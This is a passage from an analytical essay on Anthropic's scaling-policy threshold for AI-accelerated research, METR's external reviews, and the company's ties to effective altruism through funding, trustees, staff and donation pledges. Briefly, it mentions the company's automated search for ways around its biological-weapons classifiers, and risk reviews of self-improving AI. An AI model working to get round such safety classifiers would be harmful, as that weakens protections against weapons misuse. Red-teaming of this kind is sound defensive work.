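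3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double the rate gives 9 × 9 = 81

A speed-up that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere does not count, no matter how much of the work AI does. Anthropic added this clarification in July, saying it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and that the threshold had been hard to define.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, appeared the same day without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both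 METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic had redacted it because it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but it means that competition limits the public scrutiny that version 3 depends on.

Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than on what its current models had shown. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that the two statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of research. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met based on a forecast. But the declaration also required less of Anthropic than it once would have, since under version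 2.2 a comparable finding would have required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop theft by states.

Under version 3.4, the finding triggers Anthropic's own list of measures, some of which it had already carried out. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, reports that by October the company's automated search for ways around its biological-weapons classifiers had met its goal of at least matching the outside participants in its bug bounty, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Version 3.4 also requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. On a strict reading, even this requirement doesn't apply until Anthropic decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold.

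The finding could force a delay only under the appendix on competitors, and OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November, which postpones the next model's training by at least six weeks, therefore looks voluntary.

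## What do Anthropic's ties to effective altruism show?

When a company's restraint is voluntary, outsiders have to judge the people who run it, and many people at Anthropic come from effective altruism (EA). Vaughan knew the movement from the inside but, in the one known exchange about an AI company, did not discuss what EA had given OpenAI, let alone Anthropic. Other critics do, and they tend to treat three separate claims as one: that EA supplied Anthropic's early money and staff, that goodwill within EA protects the company from criticism, and that people in EA cannot judge Anthropic fairly because they stand to gain from its success. The first claim has by far the best evidence.

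### The documented ties

People in effective altruism have paid for anti-malaria bed nets, and many of them also concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money.

Three of the movement's largest funders invested in Anthropic early. Moskovitz and Tallinn joined the first round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid $500 million for non-voting shares in a $580 million round in 2022. That August, Scott Alexander wrote in an essay excerpted in Scene Wiki's *Anthropic* that most of the round came from "rationalists and effective altruists" who believed the company's safety pitch. Rationalists are the community around LessWrong, which overlaps with EA. FTX collapsed within months because of fraud, which badly damaged EA's reputation.

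The personal links are just as close. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. He once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president. He joined the company in January 2025 and led work on version 3 of the RSP. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined that November to help design Claude's character. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind,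 xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Three of them were recruiters, so Anthropic evidently still considers EA a good community to hire from.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gave people from EA a formal role too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated mission alongside shareholders' profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company added a class of shares, held only by the trustees, that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the arrangement to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company's success.

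Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Zach Robinson ran Effective Ventures US, an EA umbrella organisation, and later the Centre for Effective Altruism, Vaughan's old employer. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl led a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Amodei and Karnofsky. Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

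That was a narrow group to represent the interests of humanity, but most of its members have left. Bahl and Robinson left in January, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, was joining the Trust. Shah was then the last of the original five. The early trustees had made little use of their power. When only three of them remained, a critic complained that they had appointed one director although they could have appointed three out of five. Directors chosen by the Trust have since become a majority of the board, as Anthropic noted when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined. The Trust therefore gained its full power only after most of its EA members had left. Its independence is still limited, because existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

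All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Using an estimate that each holds about 1.8% of the company, Transformer calculated that the pledges were worth roughly $5.4 billion each at February's valuation of $380 billion, or $37.8 billion together, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has donated in its history. At a valuation near $2 trillion, the same stakes would be worth about five times as much. The founders don't have to give to EA causes, but given their history, much of the money will probably go there. Employees are also giving, and one says Anthropic matches early staff's donations three to one on up to half of their shares.

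80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, also continues to list jobs at Anthropic. It appears to list mostly safety-related roles, though one LessWrong commenter thought a few of them could do good only by making Anthropic more powerful. In May 2023 a critic asked the service to put a warning about OpenAI and Anthropic in its job descriptions, since many readers never see its other advice. The critic worried that an organisation known for helping people do good lends its reputation to any company it lists.

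### The dispute about candour

Given these ties, two remarks in a 2025 Wired article surprised many people in EA. Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said she had met effective altruists there but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

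A widely read post on the EA Forum listed the ties and called it dishonest to suggest they were weak. Its author did not mind if the two women rejected the label, but thought they could have said that EA's principles motivate many people at Anthropic. Because they did not, the author trusted the company less to be honest when the stakes are higher.

Askell's remark is easier to defend. She was describing the company, and she is open about her own history. *About Me* dates her involvement in EA to around 2010. Amodei must know a great deal about the movement, since her husband co-founded two of its best-known institutions, though she may well no longer identify with it. Those institutions were still thriving when she called the term outdated. Commenters also found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said that both were excited about EA. Others thought it was unfair to bring this up, and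 the case against her remark doesn't depend on it.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that almost anyone looks bad when a journalist searches for their most hypocritical-sounding quotes, but also wished the company were less evasive. The employee described Anthropic as far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, though far less than an EA organisation. That description seems about right. The most likely motive for the evasion is that EA had become a liability, first because of FTX and then because many people in the technology industry blamed the movement for the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. This is ordinary corporate spin, but Anthropic asks the public to trust its word on much more serious matters.

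### Would Anthropic have managed without EA?

EA's money and people matter to the charge of speeding up the race only if Anthropic could not easily have replaced them. Tallinn expects that venture capitalists would have funded the company anyway, perhaps on better terms. He thinks the founders just didn't want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He allows that having investors who cared about safety may have helped with the first hires.

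Tallinn's general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, which works as a hedge. If AI advances quickly, his shares become more valuable when safety work most needs money, and if AI stalls, he loses money that was less urgently needed. The hedge makes sense only if his investments do little to speed up AI, so it depends on the same claim about venture capitalists. Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans, help with something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour.

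The people would have been harder to replace. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for 13 years, argued on X in 2026 that EA had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies, and that much of the part of EA concerned with extinction now supplies talent to Anthropic. He is normally a little sceptical about blaming anyone for the AI race, because someone else might have done the same work. He thinks this excuse is weaker for people in EA, because their combination of traits and views is unusual. Even so, he thought EA's overall effect on extinction risk was probably good, though he was very uncertain.

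Alexander replied that if MIRI had had its way, Anthropic would not exist, no safety-minded people would have joined AI companies, and xAI, Meta and OpenAI would be racing one another with hardly any alignment research. The world would have gained a couple of years, which he considers pointless. He thinks what matters is the time between people recognizing the danger and the danger arriving, and that a delay would have postponed both equally. If he is right, Anthropic adds almost no risk by speeding up the field, but this is probably too strong. Powerful models do alarm people in a way that arguments don't, yet research and legislation also take time, and some of both had begun before the models became frightening.

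They also disagreed about honesty. Bensinger accused Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy of playing down their fears to look respectable. Alexander pointed out that Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50% and that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that a number given on stage in reply to a question is hardly a warning to the public. He wanted to judge Anthropic by its average message, giving more weight to what the company displays more prominently. He also complained that Amodei had told lawmakers that long-term risks were abstract and distant while expecting extremely powerful AI within years. Bensinger has the better argument, at least about Amodei's earlier statements, but it applies less well to September 2026, when Amodei publicly agreed with most of what Jacob Coxon had said on resigning.

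Another participant, who talks regularly with the people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, said that Bensinger had badly misdescribed them, though parts of his description fitted Anthropic's leaders. This person believed that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5% and that the Open Philanthropy group generally puts it higher. If so, Anthropic and its associates in EA disagree on the central question of how likely such a catastrophe is, and critics cannot infer the company's beliefs from its ties to them.

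Carlsmith's reasons for joining illustrate the gap. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders cannot, and he feels worse about the present when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he says he could work there without believing this, as long as his own work does good, just as a safety researcher might do good inside a worse company. This is a reasonable defence of one person's choice, but it does less to answer Bensinger, who worries about what happens when hundreds of people make it. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the field's talent, and says he is mostly just accepting that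 he adds to the problem.

### Does goodwill protect the company?

In August 2022 Alexander wrote *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, an essay on whether people who fear AI should turn against the companies building it. It opens with an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists attend the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22*, 2022). Alexander thought AI safety really worked this way. One proposal was to copy actual environmentalists and become hostile, even if that only meant glaring a little at friends who took jobs in capabilities research.

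But Alexander worried that criticism mostly discourages the most careful companies. He argued that a shaming campaign would do the most harm to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed safety researchers and took their arguments seriously. Still, he guessed that it was "probably only a matter of time" before Anthropic built the kind of thing it warned about.

People then began to cite the essay as an authority against slowing AI. In *Open Thread 268*, in March 2023, Alexander asked them to stop. "I'm not against it," he wrote, explaining that he had been trying to describe the state of the discussion. He had said much the same in September 2022, when he called the essay an overview of different opinions, according to Scene Wiki's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*

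The argument also has a gap. If shame makes a company behave better, criticism does the most good where it hurts most, but a company can also respond to shame by distancing itself from its critics, which is roughly what Anthropic appears to have done in Wired. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* offers another explanation for the friendliness. Most environmentalists don't accept that fossil fuels will be an important part of the future, whereas AI safety researchers believe that AI will be the most important part, sometimes more firmly than the people building it, so it is not surprising that some of them go on to found AI companies.

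Some evidence suggests that goodwill has kept people quiet, though the clearest example concerns OpenAI. *What just happened?* describes its author's horror at rereading an old post on the subject and finding they had voted strongly against it, probably because they feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

The public evidence about Anthropic points mostly the other way. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023) asked for more kindness towards safety researchers at these companies. EA Forum readers voted it down to a score of minus four, although some had misread it as a defence of capabilities work. The post about candour scored 283. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents belong to EA or come from it, and FTX made many people there slower to trust friendly billionaires. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety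 research* saw only a marginal difference between the moral character of Anthropic's leaders and that of FTX's. Still, voting on a forum carries no risk, and people who hold back criticism because they want a job or a grant leave no record of it.

### Do financial stakes bias EA's judgement?

The pledges change the conflict of interest but do not eliminate it. At February's valuation, each founder would keep about $1.4 billion after giving away 80%. A founder who hopes to save lives with $5 billion also has an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise, as do charities that expect some of the money. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, suggested that donors give sooner because a wave of money from Anthropic might later reduce the good each dollar does. One commenter on the EA Forum said that nobody should treat EA as a credible judge of cryptocurrency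 or of Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded, and that Anthropic is a worse case because AI is one of EA's main concerns.

When a LessWrong user asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares, he agreed that they could bias him. An employee who helps to decide whether a model is safe loses money by deciding that it isn't, and would lose the most if Anthropic dropped out of the race. Carlsmith planned to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to give them up if he later concluded that he should. His candour is admirable, but he still has a conflict of interest. Another Anthropic employee thought that shares mattered much less than friends, status and a secure job. That may be true, in which case refusing shares would solve only a small part of the problem.

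The same difficulty affects the outside reviewers the current RSP relies on. Anthropic requires them to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies, and several other groups have published no policy on donations from those companies' employees. Transformer disclosed that it has a stake too, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

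Proof that money has changed anyone's verdict on Anthropic is much harder to find. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", but a funder could also turn down PauseAI because it disagrees with the group's strategy. METR's reviews are the best evidence against the claim that money has changed verdicts. Its staff share much of Anthropic's outlook, but they still found the company's case on misalignment far from adequate. They reached that judgement before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and most of the promised donations had not yet arrived.
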